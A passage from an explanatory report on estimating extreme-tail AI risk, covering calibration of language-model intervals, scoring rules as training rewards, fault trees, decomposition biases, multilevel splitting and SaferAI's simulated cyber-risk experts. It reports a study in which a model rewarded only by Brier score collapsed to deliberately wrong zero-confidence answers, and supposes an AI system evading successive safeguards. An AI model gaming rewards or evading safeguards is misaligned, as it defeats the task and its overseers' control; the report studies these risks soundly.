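One fix that needs no retraining is to draw an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles at each end. If the 75% quantile is $4 million and the 90% quantile is $6 million, the curve puts the 99% quantile at $11 million. In a test of this fix, 1.6% of outcomes fell below the 1% quantile and 1.6% rose above the 99% quantile. The test did not cover more extreme quantiles. An exponential tail thins out quickly, so it would be risky to use for losses that can be a hundred times larger than usual.

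Developers can also train a model on more extreme quantiles from the start. Chronos-2, another time-series model, learns 21 quantiles, including the 1% and 99% ones. In a smaller comparison, 0.9% of outcomes fell below its 1% quantile and 1.6% exceeded its 99% quantile. But accurate extreme quantiles don't ensure accurate less extreme ones. The range from the model's 10% quantile to its 90% quantile contained only 74% of outcomes instead of 80%.

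### Reading a distribution from token probabilities

When a language model produces text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Epstein and colleagues built an interval from these probabilities instead of using the one the model states. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer with a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities of the whole numbers among these tokens to add up to 1, then selected numbers from most to least likely until their combined probability passed the target level. The interval runs from the smallest selected number to the largest.

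| Target level | Coverage, asked directly | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, asked directly | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 28 | 33 | 21 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 56 | 53 | 43 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 238 | 191 | 109 |

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities therefore reflected much more uncertainty than its stated intervals. The method needs little compute and no calibration questions. But its 99% intervals still missed the true value ten times too often, and coverage barely rose between the 95% and 99% levels. Any number outside the top 20 tokens gets a probability of zero, so the method can't reliably provide a 99.99% bound. It also requires the developer to reveal enough token probabilities, which the other two companies did not do.

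Models that reason before answering pose a further problem because their probabilities depend on that reasoning. Epstein and colleagues argue that a single line of reasoning makes a model's distribution too narrow, and that averaging over many separate attempts restores some of its width.

An assessor can also widen the distribution by choosing a temperature, T, above 1, raising each probability to the power 1/T, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Epstein and colleagues propose choosing the T that gives the best interval score on training questions and then using it on new ones.

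The temperature changes the probabilities of rare outcomes by a far larger factor than those of common ones. If a model gives two outcomes probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the smaller one to about 9%. The same temperature would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A temperature that corrects 90% intervals could therefore badly distort the far tail, and checking for that would take thousands of questions.

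### The truncated-belief hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues suggest that coverage stays flat as the requested level rises because a model has access to only a slice of its own distribution each time it answers, which they call a "perception tunnel". In their account, the model's evidence implies a distribution F for the answer, but on each attempt the model uses a randomly positioned slice containing a share β of F's probability and gives the slice's quantiles as if they were those of F.

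If F is well calibrated, an interval with nominal level 1 − α contains the true value with probability β(1 − α). With β at 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. These figures fit GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage reasonably well, given the size of the test.

The hypothesis also suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times and take an extreme quantile of the answers. To estimate a 99.5% quantile, the assessor asks for that quantile each time and uses the value that 99.5% of the answers fall below.

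If the hypothesis is true, this recovers the right quantile of F without anyone knowing β. Let τ be the requested level. A slice that starts at probability level I gives an upper bound at level I + βτ of F. Since I is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 − β, the τ quantile of these levels is

τ(1 − β) + βτ = τ.

Epstein and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the correct quantile of F as the number of answers grows, but they report no test of it on a language model. A basic test would ask a model the same question several hundred times. If F is a normal curve and β is 0.65, requests for the 99.5% quantile should produce answers ranging from 0.4 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The lower and upper ends of the intervals should also rise and fall together. If the model gives almost the same narrow interval every time, truncation can't explain its overprecision.

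A stronger test would use the estimator on questions with known answers and count how often the true value exceeded the resulting bounds. Estimating a 99.5% quantile takes at least 200 answers per question, and a 99.99% quantile takes about 10,000. Even a successful estimator recovers only F, so if the model's evidence leaves out a class of accidents, more sampling won't add them.

### Recovering the distribution from internal activations

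Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to predict its results using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and recorded activations from its last eight layers before it produced any part of the next number. They then trained a probe, a small separate neural network, on these activations to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The training data included 100 sampled answers for each series.

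On synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's own samples, so the model's activations carry information about how widely its answers will vary. That share was 82% for a probe trained on some collections of real data and tested on others, and 68% for a probe trained only on synthetic series and tested on real ones.

These percentages measure agreement with the model's samples, not with the truth. If Llama always answered "5" and the correct number was 500, a probe that predicted "5" with no uncertainty would get perfect coverage. The probe predicts what a model would say with less computation than sampling, and its predictions reproduce any overprecision in the model's answers. An assessor would still need to calibrate those predictions against known outcomes. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

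### Scores as training rewards

Developers can also train a model with reinforcement learning, using a scoring rule as the reward. Most of this work scores probabilities instead of intervals. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, rewards forecasting agents according to the Brier score of their event probabilities. The Brier score gives almost no incentive to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero, as the section on scoring rules explained.

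A proper score can also fail as a reward if the model chooses the answer it is scored on. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. When the Brier score was the only reward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.6 percentage points, but accuracy also fell, from 11.4% to 0.1%. If a model's best answer is 20% likely to be right, giving it with 20% confidence has an expected loss of 0.16, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has no loss.

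Rewarding correctness as well prevents this collapse. With both rewards, accuracy was 18.9% and the gap was 19 points, compared with 21.3% and 49 points when only correctness was rewarded. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that a reward combining correctness with a bounded proper score favors both accuracy and calibration, and reports substantially better calibration with little loss of accuracy.

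A bound on a fixed quantity doesn't have the same loophole, because the model can't make next year's losses easier to predict by choosing a worse answer. The logarithmic interval score that Qin and Andriushchenko used for grading could therefore serve as a reward. It is proper, and it stops questions with huge answers from dominating training. For an upper bound alone, the equivalent reward is the pinball loss on the logarithm.

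Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, came closer to training for good intervals. Their model gives 12 answers to each question, and each answer is rewarded by how much it improves the CRPS of the whole group. Suppose the truth is 5 and a group has three answers, 3, 4 and 8. If each were scored separately by squared error, 8 would do worst. Under the group reward, 8 gets 0.36, the same as 4, because it is the only answer above the truth, while 3 gets 0.11.

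They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. The group reward gave more accurate and better-calibrated predictions than ordinary training or a reward for each answer separately. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses a similar reward for a model that spreads probability over eight ranges of program speed.

Neither reward does much to improve estimates of the far tail, which contributes almost nothing to the CRPS. Twelve answers are too few to represent a 99% quantile. Park and colleagues' formula also compares each answer with itself, so it understates the spread by a twelfth and slightly favours distributions that are too narrow.

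### Training for tail calibration

A developer can add a term to the training loss that concerns only extreme outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested two such terms on wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations, counting speeds above 12.5 metres per second (roughly the top 2.5%) as extreme. One was a penalty for poor tail calibration, which is zero when extreme winds are as frequent and as severe as forecast. The other was the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table compares the results of each with those of training on the CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

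| Forecasting method | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

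The weighted score was the safer choice, since it improved tail calibration by nearly half in every case and did little harm elsewhere. The 187% deterioration in the linear model's overall calibration was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in its tail calibration. The percentage is large because the model's overall calibration had been good to begin with.

They also trained each type of network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The CRPS and overall calibration hardly varied, but tail calibration varied widely. Choosing a model by its average score therefore does little to ensure good tail calibration.

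Wessel and colleagues wanted to use higher thresholds but didn't have enough data. The same shortage would affect a language model trained on pinball loss at the 99.99% level. Each outcome below the bound pushes it down slightly, and only an outcome above it, expected once in 10,000 cases, pushes it back up. A set of 500 training questions would probably include no such outcome, so the reward would favour lowering the bounds until they met the largest outcomes in the data.

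*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing this kind of training with a separate calibrator given the same data, model and computing budget. Otherwise, researchers may credit training with an improvement that a much simpler correction could have made. In risk assessment, they would also have to set aside some resolved questions for a final test, leaving even fewer extreme outcomes for either method to learn from.

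## Breaking a rare catastrophe into estimable parts

No realistic set of test questions contains enough extreme outcomes to calibrate a bound at the 1 in 10,000 level. Decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by replacing one question about a rare event with several about more common ones. If an attack needs four things to happen, each with a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, it succeeds 1 time in 10,000. An assessor can test a forecaster's 10% estimates far more easily than a single estimate of 1 in 10,000. But errors in the estimates also multiply. If each chance is really 15%, the attack succeeds about five times as often as the forecaster thinks.

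### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from something that goes wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a hospital loses grid power once every two years. Its backup supply fails in 3% of those outages, and in 10% of those failures, the ventilators' batteries run out before power returns. The hospital should expect ventilators to stop 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.0015 times a year, or about once in 670 years.

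The general rule for a chain of events Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ is

P(all three) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂ | Y₁) × P(Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂),

where the bar means "given that". Each probability has to take account of everything earlier in the chain. The hospital's 10% must describe outages in which the backup has also failed. If those happen mostly during severe storms, when repair crews are slow, the right figure might be 40%, even though batteries run out in only 10% of ordinary outages.

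A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The backup supply fails if the generator doesn't start (2%) or the switch that connects it jams (1%). Analysts call this an OR gate. If the two causes are independent, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. If the hospital bought a second generator, it would have no working generator only if both failed. This is an AND gate, and the probability is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, as long as nothing can disable both generators at once. The possibility of a flood in the basement that houses them would make that figure far too low, which is the problem the WASH-1400 analysts had with their pumps. Analysts often use fault trees to work out the probabilities on the branches of an event tree.

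The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a handbook on fault trees in 1981, after the accident at Three Mile Island. NASA preferred qualitative methods until the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* showed the value of numerical ones, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Murray and colleagues apply the same approach to AI. They multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by the probability that an attack succeeds at every step and by the harm it causes. A later section covers the cyber risk models they built this way.

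### Six uncertain factors

The hospital's probabilities were single numbers, but analysts are usually unsure of each one and give a range. Monte Carlo simulation combines these ranges. A computer draws one value at random from each factor's distribution, multiplies the values together, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The 95% quantile is then the value that 95,000 of the products fall below.

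Suppose the yearly damage from one type of cyberattack is the product of six factors, with these medians: 30 criminal groups, 10 attempts per group, a 10% chance that an attempt gets into a network, a 10% chance that it then spreads, 20 sites damaged when it does, and $50,000 of damage per site. Each factor is lognormal, with a 90% interval from a third to three times its median. The median yearly damage is $3 million.

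Multiplying the six upper ends gives 3⁶ = 729 times the median, or $2.2 billion. If the factors are independent, the chance of exceeding that amount is only about 1 in 36,000, because all six are very unlikely to be high together. If every pair of factors has correlation ρ, the 95% quantile is the median multiplied by 3 to the power √(6 × (1 + 5ρ)).

| Correlation between factors | 95% quantile as a multiple of the median | 95% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
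|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | $44 million | $1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 154 | $460 million | $260 billion |
| 1 | 729 | $2.2 billion | $8.9 trillion |

An analyst who runs the simulation without entering correlations assumes they are zero, which is rarely safe for a new technology. One AI model could help more groups get started, break into more networks and do more damage once inside. The errors in the estimates can also be correlated, because an analyst who underrates the attackers will probably set several factors too low. If the true correlation is 0.5, there is a 19% chance that damage exceeds the "95%" bound of $44 million.

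The $8.9 trillion in the last row is absurd, partly because of the choice of curve. It requires every factor to be 12 times its median, which would mean that 120% of attempts get into a network. A distribution that stops at 100%, such as a beta distribution, would avoid this but would also change the bound, and the analyst has little evidence about which curve to use that far into the tail.

Suppose the factors are independent, but the analyst's 90% intervals contain the truth only 65% of the time. This is realistic because coverage in QuantSightBench, the test based on news questions, was between 61% and 79% for the eight models listed earlier. If the misses split evenly between the two ends and the errors still follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, damage exceeds the $44 million bound 17.5% of the time instead of 5%. Each factor exceeds its own upper end equally often. Combining six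 estimates averages out some of their random errors, but it doesn't correct the bound when every interval is too narrow by the same proportion.

The error is larger further into the tail. Damage would exceed the 99.99% quantile of $1.3 billion about 1 time in 58, which is about 170 times as often as it should. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. If the intervals are too narrow and the factors are also correlated at 0.5, damage exceeds the $44 million bound 31% of the time.

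### Branches that nobody drew

A tree can also be wrong because it leaves out a cause. In a 1978 study, reprinted in 2012 as *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such omissions. They showed experienced mechanics a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 such cases and divided them among the branches.

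A second group saw the tree without three of the named branches. The cases from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics were even less sensitive to the omission.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or might trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. They found that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that confusion about categories adds to it.

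An assessor who asks experts to estimate five listed routes to a disaster and "anything else" will probably get too low a figure for "anything else". This is a serious weakness in trees about AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check for missing branches.

Adding branches has the opposite effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described the general pattern in 1994. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a random death in the US was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%, which was closer to the true share of 92%. But splitting unnatural causes raised that estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of 8%.

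An assessor can push an estimate up by listing more routes to a disaster. If a forecaster never gives any route less than 1%, a list of 100 independent routes produces a total risk of at least 63%. Adding up routes avoids missed causes but doesn't prevent exaggeration, so it helps to ask for the total separately and investigate any large difference between the two figures.

### When splitting a quantity helps

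*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports the most informative experiment on multiplying estimated parts. Some of the 280 participants estimated quantities directly, while others estimated parts that the experimenters then multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which answers were wrong for six of the ten quantities.

| Quantity | Asked directly | From parts |
|---|---|---|
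| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or above. For three of the four smaller quantities it increased the error, most of all for the question about Argentine immigrants. In both that question and the one about bank failures, people started from the US population, which many of them didn't know well. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition helps when a quantity is both very large and very uncertain, and when people can estimate the parts better than the whole.

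Decomposition improves on a direct estimate only if the parts can be estimated much more accurately than the whole. With six parts whose errors are independent and equal in size, each part's typical error on a logarithmic scale must be 41% of the direct estimate's just to match it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, each must be 22%. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, also warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

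MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying both direct estimation and estimation by parts on a small group, and using direct estimation if its answers vary less. Their own data show that this test can fail when people make the same mistake. People who estimated car accidents directly agreed with one another more than those who used parts, but their answers were wrong by a factor of 93.

The study is less informative about tail bounds, because participants gave no intervals, only the chance that their answer was within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly estimated that chance at 38.9% on average, but only 10.9% of their answers were that close. With decomposition, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Overconfidence was therefore about four percentage points lower with decomposition, because confidence fell more than accuracy did.

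The experiment also used large numbers, but catastrophe estimates are usually small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too high for numbers like 1 in 10 million, for the same reason they guess too low for large ones, but did not test this.

### Whether long chains push estimates too low

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. One surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, but critics of decomposition consider this kind of error typical. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* cites essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) and Gwern Branwen (2019), both of which argue that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions reliably makes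 events seem too unlikely.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so each near-certain step they add lowers the estimate too much. Ten steps that are each 99% likely have a combined probability of about 90%, but a forecaster who gives each one 90% gets about 35%. A chain also describes only one route to the catastrophe, so the estimate leaves out the chance that it happens by another.

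The most important reason is that people don't update enough on the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is much stronger than pundits believe and has a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages. Otherwise the chance is 45.6% per stage, so the average across the two cases is 50%. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the true chance of surviving all six stages is 6.1%. A candidate who survives the first five is probably the strong kind, so the right probability for the last stage is 80% rather than 50%.

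An AI system that has already evaded two safeguards is probably more capable than its developer believed, so the third safeguard is less likely to stop it than the developer's original tests suggested.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that the formula is exact and any errors come from the numbers people put into it. Some experimental evidence also supports asking people for conditional probabilities. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, some directly and some by way of a related event. For example, they might estimate the chance that a city has more than a million people if it is a national capital, the chance if it isn't, and the chance that it is a capital. Probabilities calculated from such estimates were more accurate than direct ones and more consistent when the students repeated the test.

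However, that method averages two conditional probabilities, so the result always lies between them, even if the student chose the related event carelessly. In a long chain, each extra step can only lower the result. The experiment therefore supports asking conditional questions but doesn't resolve the objection to chains.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* found no direct test of multiplying a chain of probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events. It suggests that four forecasters could run such a test in less than six hours by making 70 forecasts, some with a chain and some without. A reader of the essay pointed out that any such comparison must also control for effort, since people who break a question into parts spend more time thinking about it.

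### Decomposition by language models

The evidence is even thinner for language models. No published experiment seems to have tested the same models on the same quantities, comparing how often the true value exceeds upper bounds set directly with how often it exceeds bounds built from estimates of parts. Such an experiment would be easy to run, because many questions have known numerical answers and fatigue doesn't limit how many parts a model can estimate.

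The experiment would need to vary whether the model estimates all the parts in one conversation or each in a separate one. In a single conversation, an early mistake, such as one about attackers' skill, could affect every later answer. Separate conversations would prevent that, but the same model might still make the same mistake each time. Researchers could measure the correlation between errors on questions where the parts also have known values, then use it in the simulation instead of assuming it is zero.

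Until somebody does this, the six-factor example is the best available guide. If a model's 90% intervals are too narrow when it answers directly, we have no reason to expect its intervals for the parts to be wide enough, and multiplying them won't correct the problem.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a well-built tree with good numbers can rest on a mistaken assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility limits how small a probability anyone should accept from a risk assessment. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the assessment's argument is sound. Then

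P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The assessment supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

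One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most errors of that kind don't overturn a paper's conclusions, but some mistakes are large. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that one of Armstrong's earlier papers printed 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other papers repeated the error.

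Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and wrong calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis put the chance that a collider on Long Island would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported bound. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe Earth's destruction.

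But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, their new bound was below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the size of the floor depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest number to estimate. It might be tiny for a machine with no plausible way of destroying the planet, but it could be close to one for an AI system that its developers know to be dangerous without safeguards, if the flaw is in the argument that the safeguards work.

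An assessor who wants an upper bound can avoid estimating P(X | not A) by assuming that a flaw makes catastrophe certain. The risk then can't exceed P(X | A) + P(not A). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. It suggests a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 that the collider's safety assessment contains an error, and treats that chance as most of the upper bound on the risk. Even at the low end of that range, the assessment can guarantee only a ceiling of about 1% on the chance of destroying the Earth, which nobody should believe as an estimate. A lower ceiling would require a further argument about what happens if the assessment is wrong.

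Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw might mean the true risk is lower than stated. That is possible, but a stated risk of one in a billion leaves far more room for error above it than below. Another is that their own paper might be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and the published figure of one in a billion should stand in that case, averaging the two possibilities gives about one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure.

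A third objection is that no argument could show that the risk is acceptably low, since any argument might be flawed. One reply is that several independent arguments together can, because all of them would have to fail. A 2008 assessment of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three. First, any black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged black holes without causing harm. Third, if both of those arguments fail, the survival of very dense stars shows that black holes would grow too slowly to be dangerous.

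The floor also applies to the cyberattack example. The simulation that assumed independent factors gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage above $1.3 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the factors are correlated at 0.5, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 410. To justify the original figure, the analyst would have to be more than 99% sure that the factors are independent, and experts rarely have evidence that strong about a new kind of attack.

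### Multilevel splitting

Every chain so far has relied on somebody's judgement for its conditional probabilities. When a computer can generate the events, an analyst can instead measure those probabilities with a method called multilevel splitting.

1. Generate many random cases and score each by how close it comes to the rare event.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the cases passes, such as half, and discard the rest.
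3. Replace the discarded cases with copies of the survivors, and change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the cases reach the event itself, then multiply the shares that passed at each level.

If s is the score and L₁, L₂, …, L_K are the rising thresholds, the last of which defines the event, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

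If each level keeps half the cases, 30 levels reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. With 1,000 cases per level, the standard error is about 17% of the estimate under ideal conditions. Plain random sampling would need around 33 billion cases to match that precision. The objection to long chains doesn't apply here, because the surviving cases carry forward everything that happened at earlier levels, so nobody has to imagine it.

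Parulekar and Liu used splitting, one of the two methods compared in the section on scoring rules, to estimate how often language models with one to four layers produce rare tokens. Text is hard to change by small amounts, so they changed the models' final activations, from which a model computes each token's score. They measured the distance to the event as the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token.

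Some older methods returned zero because they searched for triggering text and found none. Another, which tended to overestimate, divided activations into two components and recombined them as if they were independent. It did worst on the rarest tokens. The splitting method gave estimates centred closer to the truth, though its errors varied more from token to token.

The new method still had to assume a shape for the tail. Parulekar and Liu drew activations from a curve fitted to real ones, and the error on their tuning tests was typically five times larger with a normal curve than with a heavier-tailed one. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit between the curve and the real activations. Some of the extreme activations may also be ones that no text could produce. The inputs were random strings of tokens, so the results don't measure how often a model would do something harmful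 in a real conversation. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

They also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to real use. Angell and colleagues make a modified version of a model that gives harmful answers to a fixed question more often, then correct for the modification to estimate how often the original model would give them.

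All these methods need a system that the analyst can run as often as necessary, and for splitting, the analyst must also be able to restart it from the point where the last level ended. A developer can do this with a language model and an engineer with a simulated reactor, although the reactor estimate is only as accurate as the simulation. But nobody can repeatedly rerun the real events that follow a criminal group obtaining a pathogen.

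A real risk assessment can still include measurements of some factors. In the cyberattack example, a developer could test how often an AI agent gets into a realistic network and how often its attack then spreads, while experts would have to estimate how many groups would try. If measurement removed all the uncertainty from three of the six factors, the 95% quantile would fall from 15 times the median to about 7 times, assuming independence. If the other three had pairwise correlations of 0.5, it would still be 15 times the median.

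## Language models as experts in published risk assessments

Risk assessments have to include estimates of things a developer can't measure, such as how many criminal groups would use a new AI agent. In a December 2025 study of cyber risk, SaferAI used language models acting as specialists to make most of these estimates. Scalable Delphi tested similar simulated experts on quantities with known values and on questions that human panels had already answered. The models' best guesses were often close to the known values or the human answers. But their ranges often did not contain the true value, and in SaferAI's study their upper tails did not widen as the risk became harder to judge.

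### Nine scenarios and one human panel

Murray and colleagues sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. They favoured combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to become easier with AI, which left nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large firms and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, the team first used past incidents and published statistics to estimate the yearly damage without AI.

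They then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They tied these estimates to two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For example, an expert might assume that attackers can freely use an AI that solves every Cybench task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate how many groups would attack. The expert then repeats the estimate for AIs that solve harder tasks, up to one that has mastered the benchmark.

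The nine participating specialists gave answers for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They answered the four-step question, in which experts state their own confidence in a range, and answered it again after an online workshop run by superforecasters.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each describing a cybersecurity specialist with different skills. They prompted each persona to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its interval implied, and give a final answer. The team used only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human specialist then checked all the models' estimates for implausible values, which is more likely to catch an extreme value than an interval that is somewhat too narrow.

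A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's essay on the method, guessed that specialists would give better estimates if someone described the AI to them and asked directly for the yearly risk. The study elicited only the separate factors, so its results can't show whether the reader was right.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

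Gaps of that size compound when the factors are multiplied. If the models' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower than the experts', their estimate of yearly damage would be 37 times lower. In the study, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was in some cases more than ten times the models'.

The agreement on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because the models and the experts started from the same figures for a world without AI, and a probability can't rise above 100%. Suppose an attack step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and the experts expect it to succeed 70% of the time with AI, while the models expect 66%. The models' probability is less than 6% below the experts', but their estimate of AI's effect is 40% lower (6 percentage points instead of 10).

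Both the specialists and the models were sometimes careless. One specialist's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The models sometimes estimated less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that it could also solve all the easier ones.

### Tails that did not widen

The human panel's distribution of total harm had a heavier tail when the hypothetical AI was more capable. Its mean lay above its 75% quantile, which happens when a minority of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the expected harm. By contrast, the tails of the models' distributions were about equally heavy at all levels of capability, and lightest for an AI as capable as the best one at the time.

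Nobody knows how heavy the tail should be, but it makes sense to be less certain about an AI that doesn't exist yet. Human experts also tend to set their upper bounds too low, so a model whose tail is lighter than theirs is probably even further from the truth.

Part of the difference may come from outliers. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, so each of nine experts supplies a ninth of the runs. If one of them sees a 50% chance of yearly damage above $1 billion and the other eight rule it out, the combined chance is 5.6%, which puts the panel's 95% quantile above $1 billion. A single outlier can therefore determine the upper bound. Murray and colleagues found that the five personas agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and suggest that the personas may have been too similar.

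### Narrow intervals that lowered expected harm

In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best AI of the time would reduce expected harm. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The models often argued in their written explanations that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The models had also been given the intervals for a world without AI, some of which were highly skewed, but often replaced them with much narrower and more symmetric ones.

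Narrowing an interval can lower the mean because of how the team turns answers into distributions. For quantities, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. They fit a and b to the expert's stated interval, and the mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose that without AI, the damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, with a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely damage to $1.5 million, with a range of $1 million to $2 million and a mean of $1.5 million. Although the most likely damage rises by half, the mean falls by more than 60% because the new range excludes attacks that cause more than $2 million in damage.

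The PERT distribution also has no tail beyond b, so in this example the 99.99% quantile without AI has to be below $19.5 million, however bad a real attack could be. This keeps absurd values out of the simulation, but an expert whose interval is too narrow rules out extreme losses completely.

Murray and colleagues warn that people struggle to account intuitively for rare, extreme events when estimating an average, and they advise against using the study's numbers directly for decisions.

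### Predicting known benchmark results

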